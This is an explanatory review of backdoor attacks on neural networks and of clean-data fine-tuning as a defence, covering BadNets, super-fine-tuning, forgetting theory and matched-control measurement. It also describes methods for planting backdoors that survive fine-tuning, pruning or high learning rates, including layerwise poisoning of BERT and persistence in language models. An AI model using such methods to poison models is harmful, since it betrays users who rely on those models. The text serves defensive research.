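# Fine-tuning on clean data to remove backdoors from trained models

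## Backdoors and the idea of retraining on clean data

A backdoor is a response that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model behaves as its user expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. One remedy is fine-tuning on clean data, which means training the finished model a little further on a small set of examples that the user trusts, in the hope of removing the planted response. This is a form of purification, a term for any change to a trained model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that removes a backdoor while keeping the model's ordinary performance.

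The problem arises because many people run models they did not train. Training a large network is expensive, so users hand the job to a cloud provider or download a trained model and adapt it. In either case, someone else has had the chance to tamper with the model.

### How altered examples plant a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated a backdoor attack that later work still builds on. They copied a share of the training images in MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They added a few bright pixels to the bottom right corner of each copy and gave it a wrong label, for example labelling a 7 as a 3. Then they trained an ordinary digit classifier on the original images and the altered copies together. In this example, the patch of bright pixels is the trigger, and 3 is the target label, the class the attacker wants the model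 to assign to images with the trigger. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered.

The training procedure itself can stay exactly as it was. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the quantity that training minimises as a sum of two parts:

Σ L(f(x), y) over the clean examples + Σ L(f(x̃), ỹ) over the poisoned examples

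Here f is the model, L is the loss (a measure of how far a prediction is from the label), x and y are a clean image and its true label, and x̃ and ỹ are a poisoned image and its label. Training can lower both parts at once without conflict because the corner of an unaltered MNIST image is always dark. A network with spare capacity can classify the digit correctly when the corner is dark and output the attacker's label when it is bright.

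Gu and colleagues tested the attack on all 90 pairings of a true digit with a wrong one. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained on clean data, and the backdoored network gave triggered images a label other than the attacker's at most 0.09% of the time. They then repeated the attack on a detector for US traffic signs, with triggers about the size of a Post-it note. The detector classified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

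An attacker may need very few poisoned examples. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked a face-recognition system with around 600,000 training images. About 50 poisoned images were enough to make the system identify most people wearing a certain pair of glasses as a person the attacker had chosen. This poisoning rate is less than one in ten thousand, far below the 10% common in later experiments.

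### What the defender has and lacks

Guo and colleagues separate attackers by how much of the training they control. An attacker with full control trains the model and can change the data, labels, loss and every setting. An attacker with partial control can interfere with only some of the training, typically by slipping poisoned examples into data that an honest party then trains on. Either way, the attacker has to act twice, once during training to plant the response and again after deployment to present the trigger. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) stress this in the taxonomy they present in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*.

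The defender in this literature acts between those two moments, and has the model's weights and can change them. The defender also has a clean set, a small number of trusted, correctly labelled examples of the kind the model is meant to handle. The main experiments in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) allow 5% of the clean training data, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. Most papers assume that such a set exists, though in practice someone has to find it and confirm that it can be trusted.

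The defender does not know the trigger or the target label, has never seen the poisoned examples, and often does not know whether the model has a backdoor at all. Without the trigger, the defender can measure how well a repaired model does on clean inputs, but not whether the backdoor is gone. The success figures in research papers come from researchers who planted the backdoor themselves and so know what to test for.

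### Eight attacks

Eight attacks on image classifiers come up repeatedly in tests of purification.

- BadNets: a small, visible, fixed patch on the image, together with a changed label.
- Blended: a second picture mixed faintly into the whole image. Chen and colleagues compute the poisoned image as α·k + (1 − α)·x, where k is the added picture (Hello Kitty, in one experiment) and α sets how strongly it shows.
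- WaNet: a small, smooth warping of the entire image. *WaNet* (2021) reports that people are poor at noticing such distortions and that networks pick them up easily.
- SSBA: an invisible trigger that differs from one image to the next, which *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) contrasts with the fixed triggers of most earlier attacks.
- Input-aware: another trigger that varies with the input, so that no single pattern activates the backdoor everywhere.
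- LF (low frequency): a trigger made of gradual changes across the image, without the sharp edges of a patch.
- SIG: a sinusoidal signal, visible as faint regular stripes, laid over images that already belong to the target class.
- LC (label-consistent; Zhu and colleagues abbreviate it CLA): the attacker first spoils the subject of images from the target class and then adds the trigger, which leaves the trigger as the easier thing to learn.

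SIG and LC are clean-label attacks, meaning that the attacker leaves every label unchanged. Someone checking the dataset by hand therefore finds no obviously mislabeled images. However, the attacker can poison only images of the target class, which limits the poisoning rate.

### Measuring a repair

Researchers evaluate a backdoored model by its clean accuracy and its attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. ASR is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. Researchers exclude inputs that already belong to the target class from the ASR, because a model with no backdoor would also assign them to that class if it classified them correctly. On a balanced ten-class dataset, including them would give a model with no backdoor an ASR of about 10%.

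A good repair brings ASR down and leaves clean accuracy where it was. Zhu and colleagues combine the two in a single score, the defence effectiveness rating:

DER = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in accuracy) + 1] / 2

A repair that lowers ASR from 100% to 0 without reducing accuracy scores 1. A repair that reduces accuracy to 0 and leaves the backdoor working scores 0. Because of the two max terms, there is no bonus for raising accuracy or penalty for raising ASR.

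In one of their experiments, they trained a standard image classifier on CIFAR-10 with the Blended attack at a poisoning rate of 10%. It had a clean accuracy of 93.44% and an ASR of 97.71%. They then applied vanilla fine-tuning, which is further training of all the weights on the clean set with the ordinary task loss, for 100 passes through the data. Accuracy fell by 0.96 points to 92.48%, and ASR fell by 15.49 points to 82.22%, so the DER is (0.1549 − 0.0096 + 1) / 2, or about 57.3%. This is only 7.3 points above the 50% that an unmodified model scores, and the fine-tuned model still assigned the attacker's label to more than four in five triggered images. Against BadNets, the same procedure cut ASR from 93.79% to 1.70% and scored 95.3%.

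DER counts a point of lost accuracy as equal to a point of surviving ASR, which won't suit every user. It also depends on how well the attack worked before the defence. One variant of BadNets started at an ASR of 74% in these experiments, so even a perfect repair could not score above 87%. DER is therefore safest when used to compare defences against the same attack and reported alongside accuracy and ASR.

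### Where the idea came from

Some of the earliest work on backdoors proposed retraining as a remedy. *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) considers a company that buys a trained network from a vendor it cannot be sure it can trust. The paper suggests that the buyer continue training the network on legitimate data, which might overwrite the hidden function and make the network "forget" the trigger.

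They tested this on small MNIST classifiers with one hidden layer. The triggers were images of the digit 4 printed in computer fonts, whereas the legitimate images were all handwritten. They trained ten backdoored networks, one for each possible target label, and on average 99.2% of the printed 4s produced the attacker's answer. After retraining on 12,000 clean images, a fifth of the number used in the original training, only 5.9% did. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell by about two points. It fell by the same amount in a network without a backdoor, so the loss came from retraining on a limited sample rather than from removing the trigger.

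It was an encouraging result on a gentle test. A printed 4 looks much like a handwritten 4, and the clean data contained plenty of those with the correct label, so retraining contradicted the backdoor almost directly. No clean image does that for a patch in the corner. (One of the ten networks had 4 as its target label, which is simply the right answer for a printed 4. The remaining 5.9% may therefore overstate how much of the backdoor survived.)

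*BadNets* contains a less hopeful result from the same year. Gu and colleagues adapted their backdoored detector of US traffic signs to Swedish ones, using only clean Swedish images. They kept the early layers, which extract visual features, fixed and trained the last three layers from scratch. The adapted model scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while a model adapted from a network without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The neurons that had responded to the trigger in the US model still responded to it in the Swedish one. An attacker could also strengthen the backdoor before the retraining. When Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights of those neurons by 20 beforehand, accuracy dropped to 45.1% on triggered signs, against 68.3% on clean ones. Because the feature layers were never retrained, the experiment gives little evidence about the effect of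 full fine-tuning.

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tested full fine-tuning more systematically, alongside a second defence called pruning. Pruning relies on the observation that backdoors tend to use neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. The defender runs clean data through the network, ranks the neurons of a late layer by average activity, and deletes the least active ones until accuracy starts to fall. With a permitted accuracy loss of 4%, pruning reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 0 on a face recogniser with a sunglasses trigger, from 77% to 13% on a speech recogniser with a noise trigger, and from 98% to 35% on a traffic-sign detector with a Post-it trigger.

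"Fine-Pruning" presents an attack designed to defeat the pruning defence. The attacker prunes the network first, trains the backdoor into the remaining neurons, and then restores the deleted neurons in a state that keeps them inactive. A defender who prunes inactive neurons removes these decoys and leaves the backdoor in place. On the face recogniser, accuracy on clean inputs had already fallen below 23% by the time pruning disabled the backdoor.

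Fine-tuning alone was no better as a general defense. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, for both attacks after fine-tuning and after fine-pruning, which is pruning followed by fine-tuning.

| Task | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | ordinary | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Faces | pruning-aware | 99.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Speech | ordinary | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
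| Speech | pruning-aware | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0.0 |
| Traffic signs | ordinary | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Traffic signs | pruning-aware | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

Fine-tuning erased one of the three ordinary backdoors completely, roughly halved the success rate of another and barely affected the third. Success rates for the traffic-sign attack stay high partly because it had no single target label, so any wrong answer counted as a success. *Fine-Pruning* attributes the backdoors' survival to neurons that stay silent on clean data and therefore receive almost no update from training on it. Combining pruning with fine-tuning worked much better and lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Liu and colleagues remark that fine-tuning and fine-pruning work equally well against the pruning-aware attacker, but in their own speech results that attack succeeded 52% of the time after fine-tuning and 0% after fine-pruning.

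They offered no guarantee that the defence would work. Fine-tuning starts from weights the attacker chose, and they could not rule out that an attacker could find weights from which ordinary training would settle nearby and leave the backdoor intact. Later attacks did survive fine-pruning. When Zhu and colleagues tested it against ten attacks on CIFAR-10 in 2023, the average attack success rate fell from 95.7% to 21.7%, but the LC attack still succeeded 78.7% of the time.

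### Three views of clean retraining

Researchers interpret such results differently. Some think the fine-tuning was too weak, and that enough clean training with suitable settings does erase a backdoor. Others, including Zhu and colleagues, argue that the training objective has to change, because a backdoored model already fits clean data so well that more of the same training barely changes the weights responsible for the backdoor. The most sceptical argue that a low attack success rate (ASR) after retraining doesn't prove removal, because the backdoor may still be in the model even if the trigger rarely activates it.

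## The view that enough clean training erases a backdoor

The view that enough clean training erases a backdoor rests on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to forget one task when it is later trained only on another. A backdoor is in effect a second task, learned from the poisoned examples. Clean training doesn't reinforce it, so each further round should weaken it. *Chameleon* (2023), a paper about making backdoors last longer, claims that forgetting will "inevitably" erase a backdoor in the long term, however strong the attacker.

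### Evidence that networks forget

*Chameleon* concerns federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and a server combines their updates. This setting is a natural test of the view because an attacker can take part once and then leave. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), a single malicious update raised the shared model's accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100%, which then declined gradually as honest participants kept training. A backdoor that used green cars faded faster than one that used a striped wall, possibly because the honest participants' own photographs were closer to green cars, so their updates overwrote that response sooner.

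Networks also forget individual training examples. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022), Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues trained models on unusual examples, then removed those examples and measured how well an attacker could still detect or guess them as ordinary training continued. In a speech recogniser, secret phrases that had appeared 20 times became about 330 times harder to guess after 10,000 further steps. After another 40,000 steps, they were only slightly easier to guess than phrases that had never been in the training data. A small language model forgot sequences of random tokens within 10,000 steps.

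Jagielski and colleagues found that models forgot repeated examples much more slowly. Images that an ImageNet classifier had trained on ten times were still easier to detect after almost 20,000 steps than images it had trained on once were after 200. A backdoor resembles the repeated case because every poisoned example carries the same kind of trigger. The study measured whether an example had left a detectable trace, not how the model responds to a trigger, so it supports only by analogy the view that enough clean training erases a backdoor.

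### The mathematical argument

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Can Backdoor Attacks Survive Time-Varying Models?*, tested the idea directly on backdoors. They studied models whose owners keep fine-tuning them as the data change, for example a road-sign classifier whose camera ages or shifts. A 2023 revision, retitled *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, adds a theoretical analysis that bounds how far poisoning moves a model from the clean solution. It also shows that clean updates bring the model back, and relates how fast this happens to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

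The starting point is the two-part training loss given earlier, now weighted by the poisoning rate α:

L_mixed(θ) = (1 − α) · L_clean(θ) + α · L_backdoor(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights. The clean loss is the part of the mixed loss that comes from clean examples, and the backdoor loss is the part that comes from triggered examples with the attacker's label. Let θ_p be the weights that minimise the mixed loss, and θ_c the weights that minimise the clean loss alone.

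The analysis assumes that the loss is strongly convex and smooth. Strongly convex means that it curves upwards in every direction, everywhere, by at least some fixed amount μ > 0, like a bowl with one lowest point and no flat floor. Smooth means that its curvature never exceeds some fixed amount M, so its slope cannot change abruptly. Under these assumptions, the textbook version of each part of the argument is only a line or two long.

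At θ_p, the pull of the clean data and the pull of the poisoned data cancel out, so the slope of the clean loss there equals α/(1 − α) times the slope of the backdoor loss, in the opposite direction. Strong convexity means that the slope of the clean loss at a distance d from its minimum is at least μd. Together these give:

‖θ_p − θ_c‖ ≤ α / [(1 − α)μ] · ‖∇L_backdoor(θ_p)‖

The less data the attacker poisons, and the more sharply the clean loss curves, the closer the backdoored model must lie to a clean one. Now suppose that poisoning stops and the owner takes k steps of gradient descent on the clean loss, with a learning rate η no greater than 1/M. The remaining distance then obeys:

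‖θ_k − θ_c‖ ≤ (1 − ημ)^k · ‖θ_p − θ_c‖

Each fine-tuning step reduces the model's remaining distance to the clean solution by at least a fixed fraction. A higher learning rate increases that fraction, as long as it stays below the limit set by the smoothness assumption. Because the clean solution doesn't depend on the poisoned data, a model that gets close enough to it should stop responding to the trigger.

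A model with a single weight, θ, illustrates how clean training can remove a backdoor. Let the clean loss be θ²/2, with its minimum at 0, and the backdoor loss (θ − 1)²/2, with its minimum at 1. If a tenth of the data is poisoned, the slope of the mixed loss is 0.9θ + 0.1(θ − 1) = θ − 0.1, so training settles at θ = 0.1. Training then continues on the clean loss alone. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies θ by 0.9, and θ first falls below 0.01 after 22 steps. With a learning rate of 0.5 this takes four steps, and with a learning rate of 1 the first step reaches the minimum. Above 2, each step overshoots by more than the last and training diverges.

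Doubling the share of poisoned data to a fifth moves the starting point to θ = 0.2, and 29 steps are then enough at the original learning rate. If this model is a fair guide, heavier poisoning makes the backdoor last a little longer but cannot make it permanent.

### How long backdoors survived in experiments

Li and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained a classifier on half of the training images and used the other half for a series of updates. Before each update they rotated the images by a further 2° to imitate a slowly turning camera. Each update consisted of five passes through the newly rotated images at a learning rate of 0.01. The updates kept a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy at 83% or more, whereas without them it fell from 92% to 47% over the series.

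The default trigger was a 4 × 4 pixel yellow square added to 5% of the images. The attacker poisoned either the initial training data or the data for the first update, and every later update was clean. Li and colleagues define a backdoor's survivability as the largest number of updates after planting during which the ASR stays above a chosen threshold. They followed each backdoor for 14 updates, so the maximum is 14. The table gives averages over five runs.

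| Dataset | Data the attacker poisoned | Updates with ASR above 25% | Above 50% | Above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | initial training | 9.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | first update | 5.4 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| MNIST | initial training | 14.0 | 13.8 | 13.4 |
| MNIST | first update | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

On CIFAR-10 the backdoors fade, as the argument predicts. Those from the initial training last longer, and Li and colleagues suspect that full training spreads the trigger's features more widely through the network. The third row fits the view much less well. On MNIST, a backdoor from the initial training still worked more than three-quarters of the time after 13 clean updates on average. A larger trigger also made backdoors last longer on CIFAR-10. When the square covered 16 × 16 pixels, a quarter of the image, the ASR stayed above 50% for more than 12 updates whichever data the attacker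 had poisoned. The paper's abstract claims that one-off attacks do not survive "past a few model updates", even with aggressive trigger sizes, but its own default results do not support this.

The poisoning rate also had mixed effects. When the attacker poisoned the first update, raising the rate from 1% to 20% kept the backdoor above the 25% threshold for 7.4 updates instead of 4.4, which is consistent with the bound. The same increase in the initial training data shortened survival from 12.2 updates to 5.4, although the runs at 20% varied widely. The bound does not predict this reversal, and later work on vanilla fine-tuning also found backdoors harder to remove when the poisoning rate was low.

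Drift, meaning the change in the data between updates, greatly shortened the backdoor's survival. When the attacker poisoned the first update and the data was not rotated afterwards, the backdoor stayed above 25% for 9.4 updates. Rotations of 2°, 4° and 6° per update cut this to 5.4, 4.0 and 3.4 updates. Changes of hue worked faster still, and the largest that Li and colleagues tried cut survival from 9.6 updates to 1.4. They attribute this to a network losing old features sooner when it has to learn more new ones.

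The learning rate had the strongest effect. In the same attack, raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the backdoor's survival from 5.4 updates to 1.0, and raising it to 0.5 cut survival to 0.2. Increasing the passes through the data from five to 20 per update helped less. The backdoor then lasted 2.2 updates, so it took more training in total (about 44 passes, compared with 27) to bring the ASR below the threshold. Li and colleagues then used a schedule that raises the learning rate steadily from zero to 0.5 and lowers it again. A single update under this schedule brought the ASR below 25% in nearly all settings with the small trigger, including on MNIST, and hardly changed clean accuracy. Super-fine-tuning, a defence designed to remove backdoors, also relies on high learning rates.

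These results depend on the poisoning having stopped. Li and colleagues planted a backdoor in the first update by poisoning 5% of the data, then poisoned only 0.05% in each later update, about a dozen images in 25,000 on CIFAR-10. The ASR stayed above 75% for 12 of the 14 updates, and for 10.8 even under the improved schedule. The one-weight model wrongly predicts that the backdoor would fade almost as fast as with no poison, because its minimum lies at θ = 0.0005 when 0.05% of the data is poisoned. A trained network evidently needs far less reinforcement to keep a backdoor than this simple model suggests.

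These are also small image classifiers with artificial drift. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, by Cui, Han and colleagues, says that few researchers have examined whether backdoors in large language models persist through users' later fine-tuning.

### Does the argument apply to deep networks?

The theory relies mainly on strong convexity, which the losses of deep networks lack. These losses have many minima, so clean training may settle in one that the attacker's data helped to select. Jagielski and colleagues showed this in a simple case using k-means, a method that sorts data points into a fixed number of groups. They gave it data with three natural clusters and asked for two groups, which forced it to merge the middle cluster with one of its neighbours. A single outlier in the early data could decide which neighbour, and adding more data never reversed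 the choice. An observer could still tell with 97% accuracy whether the outlier had been present. In the same paper, however, large networks with non-convex losses did forget in practice, so having many minima allows early data to have a permanent effect but does not make one likely.

A second difficulty would remain even if the loss had no separate valleys. In the one-weight example, the two tasks compete for the same weight, so the backdoor barely works even before clean training. Its loss is 0.405 at the poisoned solution, compared with 0.5 at the clean one. A successful attack on a real network achieves a low clean loss and a low backdoor loss at once, and two weights are enough to reproduce this. Let the clean loss be θ₁²/2 and the backdoor loss (θ₂ − 1)²/2. Training on the mixture reaches θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 1, where both losses are zero, for any share of poisoned data. The clean loss doesn't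 depend on θ₂, so clean training leaves θ₂ at 1 at any learning rate, however long it runs. This clean loss is convex and has no bad local minima, but it isn't strongly convex because it is flat in the direction of θ₂, the weight that controls the backdoor.

Real networks fall between the two examples, since the weights that respond to a trigger usually also help process ordinary inputs. *Selective Amnesia* (2022) places them close to the second example and gives the same reason as Zhu and colleagues, that clean data barely change the weights of a model that already fits them. This would help explain the MNIST result. Rotation alone lowered an MNIST classifier's accuracy only from 99% to 91% over the whole series, so each update had little to correct.

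Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, adds some curvature in the flat directions, but very little at the strength Li and colleagues used. With their default learning rate and momentum (which carries part of each step into the next), halving a weight that had no effect on the clean loss would take roughly 14,000 steps. Their 14 updates on CIFAR-10 amount to about 3,400 steps, if the batches were the same size as in the initial training.

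These experiments also gave the model something new to learn at each update, by rotating or recolouring the same photographs a little further. A defender purifying a downloaded model usually has a fixed clean set from the distribution the model already handles well. The runs without this drift are closest to that situation, and in them the ASR stayed above 25% for more than nine updates, or around 47 passes through 25,000 images. The clean set that Zhu and colleagues allow on the same benchmark has a tenth as many images. In this setting, "enough" clean training at an ordinary learning rate can take a large part of the computation needed to train a model from scratch.

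Attackers can also design backdoors to survive further training. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, roughly doubled the lifetime of backdoors in federated learning by placing them in weights that ordinary training changes little. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, used a similar idea on models that learn a sequence of tasks. Three standard backdoors, planted during the first task, stopped working after two or three more tasks. But the weights of 200 neurons that were important for the first task moved by only 0.05 on average over four later tasks, compared with 0.36 for 200 neurons chosen at random. Attacks that tied the trigger to such stable neurons kept high success rates. The result may be weaker under plain fine-tuning, because the training methods in that study try to preserve old knowledge. Pham, Ta and colleagues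 (2024), in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, attribute the success of fine-tuning defences mainly to catastrophic forgetting, and use techniques that prevent forgetting to plant backdoors that resist these defences.

Even when the attack success rate (ASR) falls, forgetting may be less complete than the theory implies. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that a few training passes over data containing a small number of poisoned samples raised the ASR of most purified models back above 80%, while models that had never had a backdoor resisted the same training.

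## High learning rates and cyclical schedules

Fine-tuning on clean data at an ordinary learning rate can take dozens of passes through the data to weaken a backdoor, and a higher learning rate shortens the process. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence based on this, called super-fine-tuning. It differs from vanilla fine-tuning only in the learning rate, which rises and falls in cycles that briefly reach very high values.

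### How super-fine-tuning works

The schedule has a base rate of 0.0003 and two maximum rates, 0.1 and 0.001.

1. The learning rate starts at the base rate and climbs in a straight line to 0.1 over a set number of training steps.
2. It drops back to the base rate.
3. The climb and the drop repeat for about ten passes through the clean data.
4. The peak then falls to 0.001, and the rate moves between the base rate and this lower peak for the remaining passes.

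During a climb of T steps, the rate at step t is:

η(t) = η_base + (η_max − η_base) · t/T

Halfway through an increase to 0.1, the learning rate is about 0.05, or 167 times the base rate. After the switch, the peak is only a little over three times the base rate.

Sha and colleagues chose this design after comparing fixed learning rates. At 0.0001 the ASR stayed high after 100 passes. At 0.001 the backdoor faded gradually over the same period, and at 0.1 it disappeared within a single pass, but clean accuracy fell. The peaks of the cycle are meant to remove the backdoor, and the low stretches to preserve accuracy. They added the lower peak to limit overfitting. The idea of cycling the learning rate comes from earlier work on super-convergence, which found that regular changes in the rate can speed up training.

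Theory supports high learning rates better than it supports cycling them. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* derives that, for strongly convex losses, convergence is fastest when the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so the large steps come only at the start. Sha and colleagues' ablations vary the peak learning rate and the amount of clean data but not the number of cycles, so it is unclear whether repeating the peak matters, especially since Li and colleagues removed most of their small-trigger backdoors with a single rise and fall in the learning rate.

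### Results in three settings

In the encoder setting, a user downloads an encoder, a network that turns images into features, and trains a classifier on top of it. The BadEncoder attack makes the encoder give triggered images almost the same features as an image the attacker chose. If the user trains only the classifier, the encoder stays as the attacker left it. Sha and colleagues instead fine-tuned the whole model at an ordinary rate, and one pass was enough to remove most of the backdoor. (The attack was fragile to begin with. For one pair of datasets, its ASR was 0.2% even when they trained only the classifier.)

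In the transfer setting, the user downloads a complete classifier, replaces its final layer and fine-tunes it for a new task. Sha and colleagues planted backdoors in classifiers for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and adapted them to CIFAR-10 or to traffic signs. In the standalone setting, the user wants the model for its original task and would normally not retrain it. The table gives one result from each setting, both for classifying photographs into ten classes.

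| Setting | Attack | ASR before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After super-fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | BadEncoder | 99.8% | 12.7% (1 pass) | not needed |
| Transfer | BadNets | 94.5% | 22.1% (100 passes) | 9.6% (3 passes) |
| Standalone | Blended | 99.7% | 97.8% (100 passes) | 8.2% |

Clean accuracy after super-fine-tuning was 93.6% in the transfer example and 93.7% in the standalone one. The standalone result is more impressive because 100 passes of ordinary fine-tuning had barely weakened the backdoor. Super-fine-tuning also sharply reduced the ASR of the other four attacks in that setting: BadNets, LF, WaNet and Input-aware.

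It is harder to say whether any of the backdoor remained. Sha and colleagues treat an ASR of about 8% as normal for a clean model, which is about right if they counted images that already belong to the target class. If they left those out, as is usual, 8% would mean that the trigger still worked on about one image in twelve. The results for BadNets on CIFAR-10 don't resolve this, because Sha and colleagues report the ASR after super-fine-tuning as 6.9%, 7.3% and 0.9% in different parts of the paper.

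They also compared super-fine-tuning with six other defences in the standalone setting. It generally gave the lowest attack success rate and the highest accuracy, and it used the least GPU time. On CIFAR-100 it took 0.147 GPU hours, compared with 0.997 for Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs possible triggers and then trains the model to ignore them. This comparison used far more clean data than most defenders have.

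### The favourable conditions behind these results

For the standalone results, Sha and colleagues fine-tuned on a clean version of the entire training set, which is 50,000 images for CIFAR-10. A defender who has all of that data could instead train a new model from scratch, though this would take more computation.

With a fifth of the data, super-fine-tuning still reduced the Blended attack's ASR on CIFAR-10 to 4.4%. With a tenth, the ASR stayed at 95.4%, even though that is 5,000 images, twice as many as Zhu and colleagues allow the defender in their main experiments. Raising the higher learning-rate peak from 0.1 to 0.3 made the defence work again with a tenth of the data. On CIFAR-100, the change cut Blended's ASR from 98.8% to 0.4%, but on CIFAR-10 it also lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%.

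Part of this shortage may be due to too few training steps. At a batch size of 256, ten passes through 5,000 images take about 200 steps, while ten passes through the full set take about 1,960. Sha and colleagues list 500 iterations in their schedule. If the learning rate takes that long to climb to its peak, a defender with 5,000 images would switch to the lower peak before reaching 0.1. More passes at the high rate might then help as much as a higher peak, but their experiment does not separate the two.

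They also poisoned 10% of the training data in every attack, a rate that favours the defender according to *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023). That paper tested ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 at fixed learning rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Fine-tuning worked against BadNets, Blended and SSBA when the attacker had poisoned at least 10% of the data. At 1%, the ASR fell only from 100% to 99.8% for BadNets and from 98.1% to 82.4% for Blended, while clean accuracy dropped by more than two points. The larger learning rates helped a little against Blended but reduced accuracy by more than Min and colleagues considered acceptable. Since these learning rates are well below 0.1, the experiment doesn't settle whether super-fine-tuning would work at low poisoning rates. Even where the defence succeeds, an attacker who regains access can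 replant the same backdoor faster than in a clean model.

### How large steps could remove a backdoor

In the two-weight example in the previous section, no learning rate could change θ₂, the weight that controls the backdoor. Since large steps do remove some real backdoors, the two tasks must interact somehow, and a small change to the example shows one way this could happen. Let the clean loss be:

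L_clean(θ₁, θ₂) = ½ θ₁² (1 + θ₂²)

Suppose the backdoor works when θ₂ is near 1. The clean loss is zero whenever θ₁ is 0, whatever the value of θ₂, but its curvature in the θ₁ direction is twice as large when θ₂ is 1 as when θ₂ is 0. Gradient descent moves away from a minimum when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature. This limit is 1 with the backdoor and 2 without it.

Training rarely ends exactly at a minimum, so we start the model at θ₁ = 0.1 and θ₂ = 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, θ₁ shrinks towards 0 and θ₂ stops at about 0.997, which leaves the backdoor intact. At a rate of 1.5, θ₁ overshoots further at each of the first four steps, and the clean loss rises from 0.01 to 0.40. The larger error pulls θ₂ down to 0.19. With θ₂ this small, the loss is flat enough for θ₁ to settle, and after nine steps the clean loss is below 0.001 and θ₂ is close to 0. At a rate of 2.5, θ₁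 never settles and training ruins the model.

In this example, large steps remove the backdoor by temporarily breaking the model's ordinary performance, which then recovers without the backdoor. This works only within a range of learning rates, which exists because the example assumes that the backdoor makes the clean loss steeper. That may not be true in a real network.

An attacker may also be able to plant a backdoor that survives any learning rate at which fine-tuning still works. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) tested this on BERT, an early language model that users commonly fine-tuned at rates between 0.00002 and 0.00005. The paper credits Kurita and colleagues (2020) with observing that higher rates remove backdoors. In a sentiment classifier, two older attacks began to weaken at 0.00005 and succeeded less than half the time at 0.00007.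 The paper's own attack, which plants the backdoor across the model's layers, kept working until the rate was so high that fine-tuning no longer converged properly.

Other results also suggest that large steps change a model less selectively. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that training a Llama 3 language model to remove one backdoor weakened others more as the learning rate rose.

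The damage may not show up on the defender's own test, either. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on clean image-caption pairs lowered the accuracy of a backdoored CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, from 63.8% to 52.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 63.2% to 56.5% on a set of scene photographs. Neither dataset was part of the fine-tuning.

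### The matched-control test

A drop in accuracy after a repair could come from removing the backdoor or from the retraining itself. An experimenter can separate the two by training a second model in the same way but without the poison, then giving it the same repair. Liu, Xie and Srivastava made a similar comparison with their MNIST classifiers in 2017.

Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, turn the comparison into a standard measurement. Their control has the same architecture, training schedule and random seed as the backdoored model. (The toolkit they use, BackdoorBench, refuses a poisoning rate of zero, so the control usually sees up to ten poisoned images. They reject it if its ASR is 5% or more.) They call the control's loss of accuracy the tare, after the weight of an empty container:

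reported cost = backdoored model's accuracy before repair − its accuracy after repair

tare = control's accuracy before repair − its accuracy after repair

Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the backdoored model's accuracy by 1.01 points and that of a control with no backdoor by 0.13, averaged over 11 runs. I-BAU, a defence based on unlearning, lowered the backdoored model's accuracy by 3.85 points and the control's by 5.70. The 3.85-point drop therefore doesn't measure the effect of removing the backdoor, since I-BAU does more harm to a model without one. Xu and colleagues also warn against treating the difference between the two models' losses as the effect of removal, because the backdoored models start with lower accuracy (about two points lower for BadNets).

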